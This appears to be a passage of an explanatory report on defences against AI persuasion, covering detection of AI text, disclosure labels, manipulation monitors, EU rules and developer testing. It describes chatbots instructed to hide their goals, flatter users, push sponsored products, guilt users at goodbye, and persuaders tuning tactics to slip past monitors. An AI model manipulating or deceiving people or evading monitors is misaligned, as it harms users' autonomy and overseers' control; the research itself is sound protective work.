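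- *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites older research on GPT-3, a model from 2020, in which training raised people's accuracy only to about 55%.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Two raters looked for AI-written survey answers, and 80% of the people they suspected also failed the researchers' other checks. The paper attributes this success to survey-takers who made no effort to hide their use of AI. Developers can also remove the signs that readers look for. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), further training on published books reduced the clichés that readers with creative-writing degrees had marked down.

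Software has become better at detecting AI-written text, but most people have not. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 72 AI models could tell who had written a document and who had come up with its ideas. The 2024 model GPT-4o got both right for 27% of documents, GPT-5.2 from 2025 for 59%, and Claude Fable 5.2 for 91%. Another current model, Gemini 4 Carbon, detected 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human authors. Detection improved almost in step with the models' general ability, so it has kept up with improvements in AI writing so far. The same skill threatens privacy, because Fable 5.2 also identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews of scientific papers.

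### Labels that name the AI and labels that name its purpose

Knowing that an AI wrote something may not protect people from it. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI. In the week before that, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such notices on 1,500 British adults, who talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and the third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which told it what to argue for and to hide that goal.

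In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a vaguer notice with 3,208 Americans. It said that people can prompt chatbots to persuade and that chatbots may present one side of an issue. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, over 2,000 people shopped for an e-book, some with help from a chatbot that promoted a randomly chosen fifth of the catalogue. One group learned about the promotion in advance and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.

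| Notice | Effect of the AI without it | Effect of the AI with it |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" label (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Opinion moved 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
| The label and the chatbot's instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Opinion moved 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
| Warning that chatbots can be prompted to persuade (Orchinik and Rand) | Opinion moved about 8.4 points | About half as much |
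| "Sponsored" labels and advance warning (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*) | 61% chose a promoted book | 55%, a fall that could be chance |

The "AI-generated" label probably failed because nearly everyone knew they had talked to an AI anyway (98–99% in all three groups). Labels do not seem to help much with written messages either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), nearly 95% of people believed the label, but it made no significant difference to how persuasive the messages were. However, the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI, especially if the alternative was a human expert.

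Telling people about the purpose worked much better in politics than in shopping. This may be because people have political opinions to defend, whereas someone choosing between unfamiliar books loses little by taking the chatbot's suggestion. Many shoppers also seem not to have absorbed the information. Even when the books were labelled, shoppers identified only about 35% of the promotion.

Each of these effects comes from a single session. Adaptation could work against users here, because they may learn to ignore a notice that appears above every chat, as people do with browser security warnings. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that their notice might weaken in this way.

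Better models could also cancel the gain. One version of GPT-4o was 37% more persuasive than another from seven months earlier. At that pace, a model's effect would double in about 15 months, enough to undo a warning that halves it. This estimate comes from only one pair of models, and a shift on a 100-point scale can't keep doubling, but a warning that cuts the effect by a fixed percentage might not protect people for long.

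A notice about purpose also works only if the company is honest. People who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured heavier penalties for the campaign, so few campaigns would volunteer them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

### Software that watches the conversation

A monitoring program can warn people as an AI tries to manipulate them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful aim. For about half of them, the chat window began flagging manipulative messages after the first few replies. The alerts named the tactic, such as flattery or false scarcity, and explained what the chatbot might be trying to achieve. People without alerts moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position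 on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for people with them.

This shows what perfect detection could achieve, because the alerts came from the plan that the researchers made the manipulative chatbot write before each reply. An AI that read only the conversation agreed with human judges barely more than chance. The two human judges agreed with each other only moderately. The researchers had also told the chatbot to back off when people resisted, which a real manipulator might not do.

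*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that had no such access. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them or pushed particular brands. The monitor ran on a separate, freely available AI model.

| Protection | How often people followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations |
|---|---|
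| None | 72% |
| A briefing beforehand | 60% |
| A briefing beforehand, with a writing exercise | 59% |
| Alerts during the chat that people could dismiss | 54% |
| Alerts during the chat that people had to answer in writing | 63% |

Only the dismissible alerts made a statistically significant difference, though with 30 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a smaller benefit from the briefings. When the chatbot steered people towards a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings, half of the unprotected group chose it, compared with 13% of the group with dismissible alerts.

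People in the study could flag any message they thought was manipulative. Four in five never did, and the alerts did not make flagging more common. So the alerts changed what people chose without making them noticeably better at spotting manipulation themselves. If this is generally true, the protection would end when the monitor was turned off, and years of using one would teach people little.

Developers can update a monitor overnight, much faster than anyone can teach millions of people something new. But whoever builds the persuasive AI can test it against the same monitor and keep only the tactics that get through. The monitor in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study also disagreed with the researchers' script on about 6 of every 28 replies, mostly by raising alerts where the script contained no manipulation, and false alarms teach people to dismiss real ones.

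### Rules against manipulation

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It also bans AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in this way. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

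The ban does not depend on users noticing anything, so it could protect people however persuasive AI becomes. But "significant harm" is a high threshold, which an overpriced hotel room or a chatbot that argues openly for a housing policy would probably not meet. Someone also has to discover the manipulation. In the shopping experiment, people correctly identified less than 10% of the promotion when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions.

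The chatbot did lose about half of its influence when it concealed its persuasion. The share of people who chose a promoted book fell from 61% to 41%, compared with about 20% expected by chance. A rule that catches only blatant manipulation could still weaken persuaders by forcing them to be subtle.

### What developers measure and restrict

Developers can test a model for manipulation before they release it. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. The researchers counted how often the AI used manipulative tactics, and separately measured how much it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. A model that uses more of these tactics might not have more effect on people.

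Results from such tests can't be compared directly if people adapt between them. Suppose a 2026 model moves opinion by 10 points and a 2028 model also moves it by 10. The 2028 model may be no more persuasive, or it may be more persuasive but tested on warier people. Including the 2026 model in the 2028 test would show which, because it would move warier people by less than 10 points.

AI companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the most serious risks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it from the risks its safety framework tracks, and said it would address persuasion through usage rules, such as restrictions on political campaigning. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework.

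Tests before release cannot show what a year of use does. An AI company could keep a long-run comparison group, as Facebook has done for ads. Suppose a company with 100 million users gave 500,000 of them a version that it had never trained to increase use, built on the same underlying model as everyone else's. If 5% of them answered a yearly survey, and the company compared those 25,000 people with 25,000 ordinary users, it could detect a difference in well-being, or in opinions the AI might be shifting, of about:

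2.8 × √(2 / 25,000) ≈ 0.025 SD

That is less than half of the 0.060 SD gain in mood from leaving Facebook in 2020. The comparison would not require anyone to notice the AI's influence on them. But it would reveal harm only after it had happened, and the company would also need to survey people who had quit.

### Limits on training for engagement

Some tactics are simple enough for companies to forbid. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested people's reactions to messages that an AI companion might send when a user says goodbye. In these messages, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon, tried to make the user feel guilty, pressed for a reply, hinted at something the user would miss or acted out holding the user back.

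Training a model on users' preferences can create a subtler pull by accidentally rewarding flattery, as Smith and colleagues point out. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. The company said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and that people in a small live test had seemed to like the result. Users are poorly placed to catch flattery themselves. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, people followed recommendations that came with flattery 77% of the time but flagged the flattery only 4% of the time.

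Companies could agree not to train models on time spent, return visits or signs of attachment. This would remove one reason for models to become harder to leave, though a better model would still attract more use because people return to things that help them. A company that did this alone might lose users to its rivals, so the limit would probably have to apply to all companies. Outsiders would need access to training records to check it.

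### Would limits keep out useful information?

A cap on how far a chatbot may change people's minds would also penalise it for informing them. Orchinik and Rand note that conversations with AI have reduced both scepticism about science and belief in conspiracy theories. Disclosure has a similar drawback. If a health agency used a chatbot to encourage vaccination, showing people the chatbot's instructions might halve its effect. Orchinik and Rand's warning did not measurably reduce general trust in AI, but they did not test whether it made people discount good advice.

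Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist, doubts that people need so much protection. In his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are hard to fool because they check what they hear against what they already believe and consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. He thinks propaganda and political campaigns mostly fail unless they tell people what they are already inclined to believe, and that people lose more by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information.

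Some of the evidence on AI supports him. Quiz takers grew warier of Claude when it argued for wrong answers, but not measurably warier when it argued for right ones. In the shopping experiment, only about 5 in 100 people switched from keeping their book to taking a dollar after learning that the chatbot had been promoting some titles.

Mercier's account is less reassuring when the AI's purpose is hidden, because people cannot weigh a motive they don't know about. A chatbot also sounds competent on almost any subject. Half of the unprotected travellers took the worse hotel, and they had no earlier opinion of it to check the advice against. When people learned the chatbot's instructions, it swayed them half as much, much as Mercier would predict. This favours rules against hidden purposes over rules against persuasion. A company would have to reveal whom its chatbot works for and what it was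 told to promote, but the chatbot could still make its whole case, with all the facts.
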